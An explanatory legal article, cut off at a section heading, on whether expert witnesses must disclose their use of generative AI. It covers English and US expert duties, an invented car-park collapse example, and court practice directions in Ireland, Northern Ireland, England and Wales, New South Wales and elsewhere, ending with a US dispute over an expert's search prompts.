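# Disclosing AI use in expert testimony and technical reports

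## What must an expert normally show, and where does AI enter the work?

Most witnesses in a court case may describe only what they saw, heard or did. An expert witness may also give opinions, because they have specialist knowledge that the judge and jury lack. For example, a structural engineer can tell the court why a building fell down. In the past few years, some experts have begun to prepare their reports with generative AI, which produces text, images, code or analysis in response to instructions. Courts, regulators and professional bodies have started asking them to say so. A disclosure duty is an obligation to reveal that use, or to hand over details or records of it. Engineers, surveyors and auditors who write technical reports outside court increasingly face similar demands. These demands add to much older duties that are unrelated to AI.

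### Duties to the client and to the court

One side usually chooses and pays the expert, and a judge with no engineering training cannot easily tell a sound opinion from one slanted toward that side. English law therefore puts the expert's duty to the court above the duty to the client when the two conflict. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014), experts must help the court on matters within their expertise and, like any professional, exercise reasonable skill and care for the people instructing them. The duty to the court begins when an engineer accepts instructions to prepare evidence, so it does not apply to an engineer who only advises the client in private.

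The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 35*, which sets out the detailed requirements for experts in English civil courts, states that evidence should be the expert's "independent product". Experts must consider facts that count against their opinion, and must say when a question falls outside their field or when they cannot reach a definite view.

Experts must also give reasons, because without them a court has little to weigh except the witness's qualifications. An English report must identify the literature and other material it relies on, along with the facts and instructions that matter to the opinion. It must name whoever carried out any test and give that person's qualifications. Where specialists disagree, the expert must summarise the range of opinion and explain where his or her own view falls within it. American federal judges expect much the same. The official committee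 notes in GovInfo's *Rule 702* (2023) reject "taking the expert's word for it" and say that a witness who relies on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. AI makes this requirement harder to meet, because an engineer may have no way to explain a model's reasoning as she would her own.

### From instruction to trial

In an invented case, the top deck of a multi-storey car park collapses one winter. The owner sues the builder, claiming that the concrete was weak, and the owner's lawyers instruct a structural engineer to explain the collapse. The builder is the opposing party, against whom the owner offers the engineer's evidence.

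In England the owner first needs the court's permission. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the section of the Civil Procedure Rules on experts, restricts expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. The engineer then receives a letter of instruction and documents, inspects the site, does her calculations and drafts her report. The report must state the substance of all material instructions, and she must sign a statement of truth. She can face proceedings for contempt of court if she makes a false statement without honestly believing it. The owner's lawyers then serve the report on the builder, meaning they formally send it. If they don't, they need the court's permission to use it at trial.

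The builder now has 28 days to put written questions to the engineer, normally only once and only to clarify the report. Her answers become part of the report, and if she does not answer, the court may bar the owner from relying on her evidence. The judge can also order the two sides' engineers to meet and write down where they agree, where they disagree and why. At trial the builder's barrister cross-examines the engineer, but can ask about her instructions only if the owner consents or the court sees reasonable grounds to think her account of them is inaccurate or incomplete.

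The case also involves discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and information before trial. (English courts call this disclosure, which is also the word for acknowledging AI use.) Discovery reaches further into the expert's work in American federal courts. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 determines what the owner's side must hand over, and the builder's lawyers can question the engineer under oath at a deposition, a recorded examination normally held without a judge present. They can then ask the judge to exclude her testimony.

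### Getting past the judge

That request concerns admissibility: whether the judge allows the evidence to be considered at all. How much the evidence counts once it is in is a matter of weight, and in a jury trial the jury decides it. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the conditions for admission. The side offering a qualified expert must show that, more likely than not,

- the expert's specialist knowledge will help the judge or jury,
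- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
- it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 2023. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the rules committee's own reporter, explains that the committee acted because many judges had been admitting testimony based on thin data or a misapplied method. They treated these flaws as questions of weight, although the rule already made sufficient data and a properly applied method conditions of admission. The amendment also pushes judges to exclude an opinion that goes beyond what its method can support.

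Federal courts judging the reliability of expert testimony start from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that made trial judges gatekeepers. It listed factors for them to consider: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the scientific community generally accepts it. Judges may add other factors or drop those that do not fit. *Kumho Tire* (1999) extended the gatekeeping role to testimony from engineers and all other experts. Some state courts still use an older, narrower test based only on general acceptance, which comes from *Frye*, a 1923 decision about a lie detector that relied on blood pressure.

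Part 35 has no equivalent of this reliability test. English courts control expert evidence mainly through permission to use it, the required contents of the report, written questions and, in the end, the judge's decision about how much of it to believe. Even under the American test, exclusion was the exception, according to the committee notes of 2000.

### Five places where AI can enter the report

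The Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses, grades uses of AI by risk in *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from "very low" for a basic internet search up to "prohibited". Spell-checking, transcription and formatting are administrative uses because they leave the report's substance unchanged. A substantive use generates or influences the report's content, analysis or opinions. The car park example shows how easily an administrative use can become a substantive one.

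**Finding documents.** Suppose the engineer receives 40,000 documents and asks an AI tool to find everything about the weight on the top deck. The tool returns several hundred documents, all relevant, but misses a contract under which the owner had the deck resurfaced with five centimetres of asphalt. This is a failure of recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Nobody can measure recall from the search results alone, because they do not include the missed documents. Searches of the scientific literature can also return sources that do not exist. According to an article on Mondaq, the judge in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case about AI-made deepfakes, rejected an expert's report because it contained three citations that AI had invented.

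**Summarising them.** Suppose the search does find the contract, in a 300-page maintenance file, but the engineer reads only an AI summary of the file. The summary may leave out the asphalt, or shorten "approved subject to a load check" to "approved". One respondent to the *Expert Witness Survey 2025* (2025) by Bond Solon, a British company that trains expert witnesses, used ChatGPT only to turn long PDF tables into Word tables, and warned that the result needs detailed checking because the tool tends to summarise along the way. The Academy rates summarising as low risk, provided the summary is unlikely to become material analysis behind the opinion. In this case the summary would become material analysis, but the engineer could not know that without reading the file.

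**Calculating.** Each column under the deck supports 64 square metres of it. The slab weighs 0.60 tonnes per square metre, and snow and parked cars add 0.25. A script written by an AI model multiplies 0.85 by 64 and gets 54.4 tonnes per column. If the concrete was sound, the joint between slab and column could carry 58 tonnes, so the deck should have stood. Weak concrete looks like the culprit, and the builder pays. Now put back the asphalt, at 0.12 tonnes per square metre. The load becomes 62.1 tonnes, the deck fails even with perfect concrete, and the owner overloaded it. (Real structural calculations are a good deal messier than this.)

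The script's arithmetic was right, and the sum would pass if the engineer redid it by hand. That would be verification, a human check of particular AI output against sources or by independent work. Validation measures how often a method gives right answers on the kind of task at hand. Neither would reveal a missing input unless the checking went back as far as the search.

When the engineer has AI turn her notes into paragraphs, it may change "possibly" to "probably" or add a reason she never had. The Academy rates AI drafting of background sections as high risk and AI drafting of the opinion itself as "extreme". It considers having AI write the whole report a breach of the expert's duties, even if the expert edits the text afterwards. Lawyers sometimes supply the draft. After one solicitor insisted on giving an expert an AI-generated draft report, Mr Justice Waksman, a High Court judge,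 called this "a gross breach of duty on the part of the solicitor", the Law Society Gazette reported in November 2025. In Bond Solon's survey, 71 experts, or 14%, said they would have accepted such an instruction. In September 2026, CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covered a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report.

**Checking the conclusion.** Finally, the engineer asks a chatbot to challenge her reasoning. One of Bond Solon's respondents uses ChatGPT this way, as a "debating board", and never for content. This may well improve the report. But a model given the same incomplete file may not raise the possibility of asphalt, and she can mistake its agreement for a second opinion. If its objections instead lead her to drop a view, AI has shaped the evidence without contributing any text, and an opposing party could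 not tell this from the report.

### What a rule can ask for

A court worried about this can adopt roughly four kinds of rule, alone or in combination. It can prohibit AI for certain tasks, require experts to ask permission before using it, allow it with disclosure, or impose a duty to verify its output.

These four approaches affect the builder differently. A prohibition lets him object if he can detect a breach, but gives him nothing to inspect. An application brings the matter before a judge early enough to attach conditions. A duty to verify leaves him relying on the engineer's diligence, and arguably she already has that duty. The law firm Kennedys, in *AI - the expectations for expert witnesses*, reads the existing Part 35 duties as requiring experts to check what AI gives them. Only disclosure is designed to give the builder information. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on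 civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended a form of it in October 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

How much information he gets depends on the level of disclosure. There are four:

1. **Whether the expert used AI.** The engineer states that she did.
2. **Which tool, for which task.** She names the product and explains that it searched the owner's documents and wrote the load calculation.
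3. **Prompts, outputs and settings.** A prompt is the instruction she gave the model, and the output is what came back. A log is a stored record of both, together with the model version and settings.
4. **Tests of accuracy.** She reports, for example, how many relevant documents the search caught in a sample that somebody had read by hand.

If she said only that she used AI, the builder would be suspicious but wouldn't know where to look. If she named the tool and the task, he would know to check the search. The log would show him that the prompt never mentioned resurfacing, and he could run a better search. The accuracy test comes closest to an error rate in the *Daubert* sense, and it could reveal that the search misses things even with a good prompt. The Academy already advises experts to keep a written record of how they used AI, including specific prompts for high-risk purposes, and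 to be prepared to disclose it in the proceedings. An expert who follows this advice will already have much of the log to hand over, whether or not a rule requires it.

### How many experts use AI

Bond Solon surveyed 525 experts over three weeks in September 2025. Of these, 106 (20%) had used AI in their role as an expert witness, up from 9.31% of the 537 participants in Bond Solon's *Expert Witness Survey 2024* (2024). No 2026 edition had surfaced by early December 2026. Most of the users had used AI for research, and others for rephrasing, grammar or calculation. Bond Solon contrasts the 20% with a KPMG figure of 65% for UK workers in general and attributes the gap to experts' uncertainty about when AI is appropriate. Consistent with that, 469 respondents (89%) wanted specific guidance on AI for expert witnesses.

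The 20% is a rough number. About 31,000 people do expert witness work in the UK, 7,500 of them regularly, according to research described in *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026). The survey therefore reached fewer than 2% of them, with no sign of random selection, and 71% of respondents work in medicine or healthcare. Respondents also seem to have had different ideas of what counts as AI. One listed Google Scholar and dictation software among the AI tools they declare in reports. Someone else using the same software could honestly have answered no, so an undercount is more likely than an overcount.

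In July 2026, the consultancy Secretariat and the e-discovery association ACEDS published a survey of the legal industry (Secretariat, 2026). It found that 17% of firms were using AI with expert witnesses and another 45% were evaluating it, while 91% of respondents had used generative AI in the past year. Secretariat's Richard Finkelman called adoption in expert discovery "nascent" and expected a rapid shift toward mainstream use within twelve months.

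## Which courts require experts to declare that they used AI?

As of early December 2026, Ireland has the clearest requirement. Any expert report prepared for its High Court since 1 September must open with a declaration about generative AI. New South Wales is stricter and requires experts to get the court's permission before using generative AI to draft any part of a report. Northern Ireland's most senior judge has signed a direction that takes effect in January 2027. England and Wales have a detailed recommendation but no rule. In the United States, the local rules on AI tend to cover lawyers' briefs but not expert reports.

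Most of these instruments are practice directions or practice notes, in which a senior judge tells litigants how to run cases in a particular court. Litigants have to follow them, and a judge can revise one much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

### Ireland and Northern Ireland

In *Guerin v O'Doherty* (2026), the Irish Court of Appeal dealt with a defendant whose AI-generated submissions cited cases that did not exist, and Ms Justice Costello set out guidelines for using AI in litigation. On 29 July 2026, Mr Justice David Barniville, President of the High Court, issued Practice Direction HC142. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Practice Direction HC142* (2026), the High Court adopted most of those guidelines but did not make disclosure mandatory for every document. A lawyer who drafts a pleading with AI need not mention it unless the court tells her to.

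Paragraphs 29 to 31 treat experts differently. According to *AI in High Court Documents* (McNicholas, 2026), the expert declares at the start of the report that "save as otherwise expressly stated, Generative Artificial Intelligence has not been used" to generate its substantive content, and that the report reflects the expert's "own opinions, knowledge and evidence". An expert who did use generative AI must disclose the nature and extent of that use, as far as the court and the parties need this to assess the opinion's reliability, independence and weight. The duty covers any material use in drafting, analysing, interpreting or generating substantive content.

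The declaration concerns using AI to generate content, but the duty to disclose also extends to analysis. If the engineer in the car park case let a model analyse the maintenance file and then wrote the whole report herself, she could arguably sign the standard declaration without qualification. She would still owe the court an account of the analysis. An expert who copies the declaration from a template and reads no further could easily miss this duty.

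The direction also requires the report to reflect the expert's own "opinion, expertise and reasoning process", according to Irish Legal News' *New practice directions on the use of gen AI in courts*. An engineer who asks a model why the deck fell, finds the answer convincing and adopts it does hold the opinion she signs, but it is harder to say whether the reasoning is hers.

Experts must independently verify anything AI helped to produce, including literature and factual assertions, and must tell the court about any limit on their ability to verify it. Checking the output with another AI tool does not count as independent verification. This requirement may be more useful to the builder than the declaration. If the engineer had read only an AI summary of the 300-page maintenance file, she would have to check the summary against the file or admit that she hadn't.

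HC142 requires the first of the four levels of disclosure and half of the second, because the expert must disclose the task but has no express duty to name the product. McNicholas advises solicitors to have experts refer to the tools anyway. The expert must disclose prompts only if nobody can assess the opinion without them. Everyone involved in a case must also be ready to tell the court about AI use if it asks, which will be much easier for an expert who keeps the written record that the Academy of Experts recommends.

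Whether a document needs the declaration depends on when it was prepared. An engineer instructed in 2024 who writes a supplementary report in October 2026 needs the declaration. The Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a companion direction for the Court of Appeal, CA 16, with the same start date, and the Circuit Court has a direction that also covers criminal cases.

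HC142 restricts the input to AI tools as well as the output. Under HC142, nobody should use generative AI on documents whose use is limited by a court order or undertaking if doing so risks disclosing them. Documents from discovery commonly carry such a limit, so an engineer holding 40,000 of them may be unable to paste them into a public chatbot, even if she declares it.

Dame Siobhan Keegan, the Lady Chief Justice of Northern Ireland, signed Practice Direction 06/2026 on 23 November 2026. From 6 January 2027 it will apply to civil proceedings, including those already under way, from the Magistrates' Courts up to the Court of Appeal, but not to tribunals. Irish Legal News' *NI* reports that the direction binds expert witnesses, among others. If a court considers it necessary for the fair disposal of the case, it can direct an expert to disclose whether she used AI, the nature and extent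 of the use, and whether anyone verified the result. Keegan, like Barniville, does not accept verification by a second AI system.

Keers (2026), a barrister, adds in *Where the burden falls, Northern Ireland's new AI Practice Direction* that the direction requires new declarations from witnesses and experts, whereas the people who prepare pleadings and submissions have express duties to verify them. Keers welcomes the decision not to ban AI or require permission for it. The power to direct further disclosure is useful to an opponent, but the opponent has to persuade a judge to use it, which requires some reason to suspect that AI mattered.

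### England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report published on 17 February 2026, proposed changing the statement of truth that experts sign under Practice Direction 35. Experts would explain every use of AI, except for administrative uses such as transcription, and identify the tools. The Council had set up the working group to examine legal representatives' use of AI, and the group asked to widen its terms to cover experts. It accepted that expert evidence "may properly include AI generated material" if the expert identifies and explains it.

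That would have covered all of level two, but the working group seemed unsure how broad the requirement should be. In the same chapter, it found it difficult to see why experts should necessarily disclose using AI for research or for extracting material from a large set of documents. Research does not fit comfortably among administrative uses, which the Council defines as generating no substantive content, so the proposal, read literally, covered uses that the working group saw little need to disclose.

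By the middle of the year the group was considering whether statements of truth, discovery and cross-examination might already be enough to test evidence. For experts, though, it was moving towards "proportionate transparency", according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026).

The Civil Justice Council published its final report on 29 October 2026. It makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. One would require experts to make a declaration if AI had "generated or influenced" the substance of their reports. The declaration would need enough detail "to enable the expert's evidence to be scrutinised and tested effectively", Legal Futures reports. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) notes that the Council also wants good-practice guidelines on AI added to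 the 2014 guidance for experts. The Council decided against making parties apply for permission to use AI, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026).

The recommendations are with the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, and until it acts, no English civil procedure rule specifically requires experts to disclose that they used AI. Even if the committee adopted every recommendation, the changes would not cover the family and criminal courts, which have their own procedure rules. One of the clearest English examples of an expert relying on AI comes from the Family Court. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a social worker used Microsoft Copilot for parenting assessments, and the judge gave the evidence limited weight even though no rule specifically required disclosure of AI use.

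*UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (Jacqueline So, 2026) reports a speech that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, gave to Bond Solon's conference in November. She encouraged experts to start disclosing AI use immediately, and warned that those who fail to declare uses that "may directly or even indirectly generate or influence" their evidence could face searching questions in cross-examination. She also advised experts to raise any intended use with the instructing solicitor at the outset, even if the instructions don't mention AI, and to check whether data protection, intellectual property or regulatory duties rule it out. The speech is not binding, but a barrister cross-examining an expert who did not disclose AI use can now point to a High Court judge who advised otherwise.

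Smith expects the declaration to cover the methodology, confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose, and "exceptionally although not always" the tool. Within eight months, the expectation had changed from every expert naming the tool to few doing so. This may reflect the working group's concern, recorded in the interim report, that naming the tool in a document might suggest that responsibility for its content had moved from the lawyer to the software.

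This worry looks weak for experts. Engineers routinely name the software behind a structural model, and nobody takes that as a refusal to stand by the results. Leaving out the name also works against the aim of letting opponents test the evidence. If the car park engineer declares that she used "an AI-assisted search, appropriate to the volume of documents", the builder learns that a search took place but can't repeat it without knowing the product, the prompt and probably the version. Taken literally, "tested effectively" would lead the Rule Committee to level three for some uses, while Smith's description suggests something closer to half of level two, so the committee will have to choose.

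### Permission first in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales acted early and went furthest. Under Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect on 3 February 2025, nobody may use generative AI to draft or prepare any of the content of an expert report without first getting the court's permission. If the court agrees, the expert must identify the parts of the report that relied on AI, name the program and its version, and attach a record of how she used it, such as the prompts, default values and variables. She must also attach any professional code on AI that applies to her.

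This is level three. It is the only rule compared here under which the builder would routinely receive the engineer's prompt. Keers was still citing New South Wales as the stricter route on 1 December 2026.

The rule burdens experts by making them apply to the court before the work begins, when they may not yet know how useful AI will be. It also has a less obvious gap, because it covers only drafting or preparing content. An engineer who uses AI only to search the owner's documents, and then writes the report unaided, can plausibly say that she never needed leave. If she is right, she has no duty to attach her prompts, even though the error came from the search.

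Other Australian courts have issued their own rules or guidance. The Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* bars the use of generative AI to rephrase a witness's written evidence, and requires affidavits and witness statements to state that it did not generate their content. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announced, on 29 May 2026, a practice direction that gives guidance to parties, lawyers and private experts. The Federal Court of Australia, a separate court, took a lighter approach in a notice of April 2025. While it considered whether to write a practice note, it expected people to use generative AI responsibly and to disclose that use if a judge or registrar required it.

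### Filings in general, and arbitration

Some courts have AI rules that apply to documents in general. The Federal Court of Canada requires a declaration in the first paragraph of a document prepared for litigation if it contains AI-generated content, wording wide enough to cover an expert report. The court issued its notice in December 2023 and narrowed it in May 2024 to cases where AI acts rather like a co-author. No declaration is necessary if AI only suggested changes or criticised a human's draft, and the human then decided what to alter. The declaration need not explain what the AI did, so this is level one only.

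Since December 2024, Ontario's civil rules have required experts to certify that the authorities and records they cite are authentic, which addresses invented references without requiring anyone to mention AI. On 13 November 2025, the Ontario Courts' *New Practice Directions on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced further directions for civil and family cases to promote transparency, accuracy and accountability.

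American rules are mostly written for lawyers. Rule 7.2(f) of the Northern District of Texas (local rules dated 3 September 2024) requires "[a] brief prepared using generative artificial intelligence" to disclose this on its first page, and the judge can order the party to identify which parts were prepared that way. An expert report is not a brief, so this wording does not cover it. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania issued a broader order on 15 May 2025, which the Civil Justice Council quotes. It covers any "other paper filed with the Court" and requires the attorney to identify the AI-generated portions, the tool and how it was used.

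Even that order fits experts badly. It binds attorneys and people representing themselves, and in federal civil cases a party normally sends an expert report to the other side without filing it unless someone later needs it in court, for instance to support a motion. A lawyer might have to disclose the AI in her own motion and have no duty under the order to ask about the AI in the report attached to it. (Some American judges have instead drawn disclosure duties for experts from existing law.)

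Arbitration is private, so a court's practice direction normally does not apply to it. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, has published a guideline on AI, last updated in September 2025. It recognises that arbitrators can direct parties, including their experts, to disclose uses of AI that may affect the evidence or the outcome, and it includes template wording for agreements and orders. The guideline is not binding by itself, so an expert may have no specific duty to disclose AI use unless the parties or the arbitrators adopt it or write something similar.

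| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it demands of experts | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, HC142 | In force since 1 September 2026 | Declare that generative AI did not create the substance, or disclose the nature and extent of material use | 1, plus the task from 2 |
| Northern Ireland, 06/2026 | Takes effect 6 January 2027 | Make a declaration; disclose use, extent and verification if the court directs | 1, plus the task from 2 on direction |
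| England and Wales, interim report | Proposal of February 2026, since replaced | Explain every non-administrative use and name the tool | 2 |
| England and Wales, final report | Recommendation, now with the Rule Committee | Declare AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for testing | 1, plus the task from 2; the tool only exceptionally |
| New South Wales, SC Gen 23 | In force since 3 February 2025 | Get leave; then identify the parts, program and version, and attach prompts and settings | 3 |
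| Federal Court of Canada | Notice of 2023, revised May 2024 | Declare AI-generated content | 1 |
| Northern District of Texas, 7.2(f) | In the local rules of September 2024 | Nothing, because it covers briefs | None |
| Arbitrators' guideline | Applies if adopted | Disclose what the arbitrators direct | Depends on the order |

No rule in the table reaches level four, so an expert can comply with all of them without measuring how often her AI tool is wrong.

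### Why experts and not lawyers?

The Civil Justice Council decided that lawyers need not declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments or other advocacy documents, and that no general rule should require them to name their tools. A barrister could therefore rely heavily on a chatbot to write an argument about the car park without declaring it, while the engineer would have to declare much lighter use.

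The working group trusted lawyers with this partly because they already have professional duties not to mislead the court or advance arguments that cannot properly be made. Citing an invented case breaches those duties whether or not anyone discloses the use of AI. The group therefore thought it was enough for a named lawyer to take responsibility for the document. It also expected AI to become so embedded in legal software that people would struggle to tell when they had used it, and feared that declarations would lead to questions and delay.

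Most of this applies to experts too. They owe duties to the court, many belong to regulated professions, and they sign a statement of truth that can expose them to contempt proceedings. Their software is gaining AI features just as quickly. Personal responsibility alone therefore does little to explain why the Council singled experts out.

The purpose of each document is a better explanation. The interim report describes its proposals as aimed at AI that generates "evidence on which the court is being asked to rely". A skeleton argument is not evidence. The judge and the other side can look up the cases it cites and decide whether the argument follows, so it matters little who or what thought of it. An engineer's opinion about concrete gets its weight partly from her expertise and how she reached it, which the court cannot look up. If a model did some of the reasoning, the judge may give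 that reasoning weight because of her twenty years of experience, even though her experience played no part in it.

The working group also saw a risk to the "level playing field between experts". It didn't explain this, but the car park case may show what it meant. The owner's engineer reports that she has reviewed 40,000 documents. The builder's engineer, who read 900 of them by hand, looks careless by comparison. When the two meet to narrow their differences, he doesn't know that she relied on a search tool, so he can't challenge her on it.

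The recommendation for witnesses of fact is stricter than the one for experts. They would declare that AI has not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, because the court wants their own recollection in their own words. An expert may let AI generate or influence her evidence as long as she explains how.

### The argument over "influenced"

"Generated" is fairly easy to apply, though heavy editing can make it unclear whether AI wrote a paragraph. "Influenced" is much harder. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that the word could cover even routine preparation and research. Their concern is about witnesses of fact, but it also applies to experts, and may be more serious for them because research is a much larger part of their job. Almost everything an engineer reads influences her report to some degree, so if AI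 ranked the search results that led her to a journal article, AI influenced the report too.

Smith's phrase "directly or even indirectly" widens the test further. Read literally, it means an expert should declare the AI summary above her web search results if she glanced at it before clicking a link, which nobody seems to want. One respondent to Bond Solon's survey declares Google Scholar and dictation software as AI tools, which suggests that some conscientious experts will declare nearly everything when the boundary is unclear.

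Declarations can also make litigation more expensive. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* reports that the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers opposed the Council's proposed declarations for fact witnesses. The association predicted "satellite litigation", meaning side disputes about the declaration that add expense without resolving the case. A vague word in a signed declaration makes such disputes more likely. The builder's lawyers could spend a day arguing about whether a search "influenced" the expert's opinion instead of discussing the asphalt.

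"Influenced" covers uses of AI that "generated" leaves out, such as a search that misses the resurfacing contract or a chatbot answer that leads the engineer to drop a doubt. If the test covered only generated content, she could leave out both and her declaration would still be true. On balance, the Council seems right to want these uses covered, even if "influenced" is a poor word for them.

Other rule-makers have tried to draw the line more precisely. The Irish direction lists activities (drafting, analysing, interpreting, generating) and limits the duty to "material" use. Arthur Cox's *Responsible use of Gen AI in court documents* (2026) summarises that list for clients without needing to define influence. But "material" is also somewhat vague. The Federal Court of Canada draws the clearest line through its co-author comparison and its exemption for suggestions and criticism. That line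 is clear because it excludes a chatbot's influence on an expert's thinking, even when the influence is decisive.

The rules also cover different kinds of AI. Ireland and New South Wales regulate *generative* AI. The English and Northern Irish texts refer to AI in general, although the Council had generative AI "particularly" in mind and consulted on whether the broader term was clear enough. A radiologist whose software marks possible tumours on a scan would probably have to declare it in London under the recommended test, but may not have to in Dublin, because the software writes nothing and follows no prompt.

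### Three borderline uses

Whether the car park engineer must declare her use of AI depends heavily on the wording of the rule, as three examples show. She might have AI search the owner's documents, then read what it finds. She might have AI turn her notes into paragraphs, then approve them. She might also have a chatbot list weaknesses in her draft, then decide for herself what to change. The answers below are interpretations of the operative words, and no court has ruled on these facts.

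| Rule | AI searches the documents | AI turns notes into paragraphs | Chatbot attacks the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, interim report | Declare on the wording, though the Council doubted the need | Declare | Declare |
| England and Wales, final report | Probably declare | Declare | Declare if it changed the substance |
| Ireland, HC142 | Declare if the search was a material part of the analysis | Declare | Arguable |
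| Northern Ireland, if the court directs | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| New South Wales, SC Gen 23 | Probably no leave needed | Leave needed | Probably no leave needed unless its text enters the report |
| Federal Court of Canada | No declaration | Declare | No declaration |

Every rule in the table covers using AI to draft a report from the expert's notes, because AI wrote words that the expert then put before the court. An engineer can argue that the ideas were hers and the tool only tidied them up if it corrected spelling and grammar, but not if it chose the words. Changing "possibly" to "probably", for example, alters the opinion. The Council's interim report lists rephrasing, strengthening and diluting among the ways AI can generate the content of a fact witness's statement.

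The rules differ on whether experts must declare using AI to search documents, which is the most important use in the car park case. Whether the search influenced the engineer's report is open to interpretation. The tool added nothing to the report, and she read real documents and drew her own conclusions, but it determined which of the 40,000 documents she would never see. Many experts would mention a junior colleague who had sifted the documents for them, and an opponent would think it fair to ask how he had chosen. The same reasoning supports declaring the AI search, so the doubt expressed in the interim report looks mistaken, at least where the expert relies on the search to conclude that something is *not* in the file.

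The chatbot is the hardest of the three uses to classify. If it raises an objection and the engineer rewrites a section, the English test applies fairly clearly. If it raises nothing and she leaves the draft alone, it has not influenced the wording, although she may defend the report at trial with more confidence. The exercise might count as "analysing" on the Irish list, or might not, if the court regards it as a check on work that was already complete. In Northern Ireland, a judge can ask whether an expert used AI even if the use was not substantial, so the judge can ask about all three uses and decide afterwards which ones matter.

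A cautious engineer could declare all of them in three sentences: "I used an AI tool to search the owner's documents and read those it returned. I used an AI model to draft section 4 from my notes. I asked the same model to criticise my conclusions, and changed one of them as a result." That would probably satisfy HC142 if she added how she had verified the material. The builder could usefully ask what she searched for and which conclusion she changed, since the declaration includes neither. Outside New South Wales, none of these rules would automatically require her to attach the prompts that contain the answers.

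## Can an opponent in a US lawsuit obtain an expert's prompts?

An opponent in federal court can probably obtain an expert's prompts, at least when the expert used AI to choose which documents to read. In November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut upheld an order requiring an environmental group to disclose the prompts its expert used to search for documents. The judge applied Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 rather than a rule about AI. Rule 26's provisions on expert reports last changed substantially in 2010.

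### What Rule 26 demands and what it protects

Suppose the car park owner sues in an American federal court. Because the owner hired the engineer to testify, she must write and sign a report, and the owner must give it to the builder even if the builder doesn't ask for it. Under Rule 26(a)(2)(B), the report must contain all her opinions, "the basis and reasons for them", and the facts or data she considered in forming them. It must also cover her exhibits, qualifications, recent testimony and pay. "Considered" is broader than "relied on", so the report must include even a test result that she read and rejected. If the owner omits required information, the judge can bar the owner from using it, or even from using the engineer's testimony, unless the omission was justified or harmless.

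The builder can also ask for more than the report. Rule 26(b) generally allows discovery of anything relevant and proportionate that no privilege protects.

Until 2010 the rule required disclosure of "data or other information", which many judges took to include draft reports and emails from lawyers. Lawyers responded by telling experts to write down as little as possible. Some clients paid for a second set of experts, who would never testify, so that their lawyers could talk freely with them. The 2010 amendments narrowed the wording to "facts or data" and protected drafts of the report in any form. They also protected communications between the expert and the lawyers who hired her, with three exceptions: her pay, facts or data that the lawyers supplied and she considered, and assumptions that they supplied and she relied on.

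Under these protections, opponents can still ask how an expert developed an opinion, as the committee that drafted the amendments explained in its notes. An expert's conversations about her opinions with people other than the lawyers remain open to discovery, as do notes of her tests.

Nobody wrote these categories with chatbots in mind, and one conversation can fall into several of them. The engineer might begin by asking a model which of the owner's files discuss weight on the top deck and finish by telling it to write up the answer as section 4. The first prompt looks like part of the basis for her opinion, and the last looks like part of a draft.

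### Oreskes and the sieve

In 2021 the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), a Boston environmental group, sued Shell companies, claiming that they had failed to prepare a fuel terminal on the New Haven waterfront for rising seas and stronger storms. The case is known as *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, but the latest ruling is captioned *v. Equilon Enterprises*. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to testify about what Shell knew of the risks and when. Much of the evidence was in documents that Shell had handed over in discovery.

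Oreskes's research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, filtered Shell's documents with OpenAI's GPT-4o on a Microsoft Azure cloud server that CLF says it rented only for this case. (*When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), by Minerva26, a company that tracks discovery rulings, reports that the pair also used GPT-4.5.) CLF says that the model returned lists of Bates numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on documents in discovery, and that Oreskes read every document listed. At her deposition in September 2025, she described using "AI as a sieve" and said that AI had generated nothing in her report.

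Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) recounts that Oreskes's report of May 2025 disclosed the AI use and identified search terms and their frequencies. Shell therefore already had roughly the first two levels of disclosure. In December 2025 it sought the third, asking the court to compel CLF to hand over the prompts and outputs. eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay Handing Over AI Prompts, Shell Contends* (2026) quotes a later brief in which Shell argued that, without them, it could not tell whether the AI had received "biased or incomplete inputs" or had excluded relevant information.

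Kaurov stated in a declaration that he had used prompts and outputs "interactively" to find potentially relevant documents and had not kept a complete log, according to The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026).

### The order of 18 May

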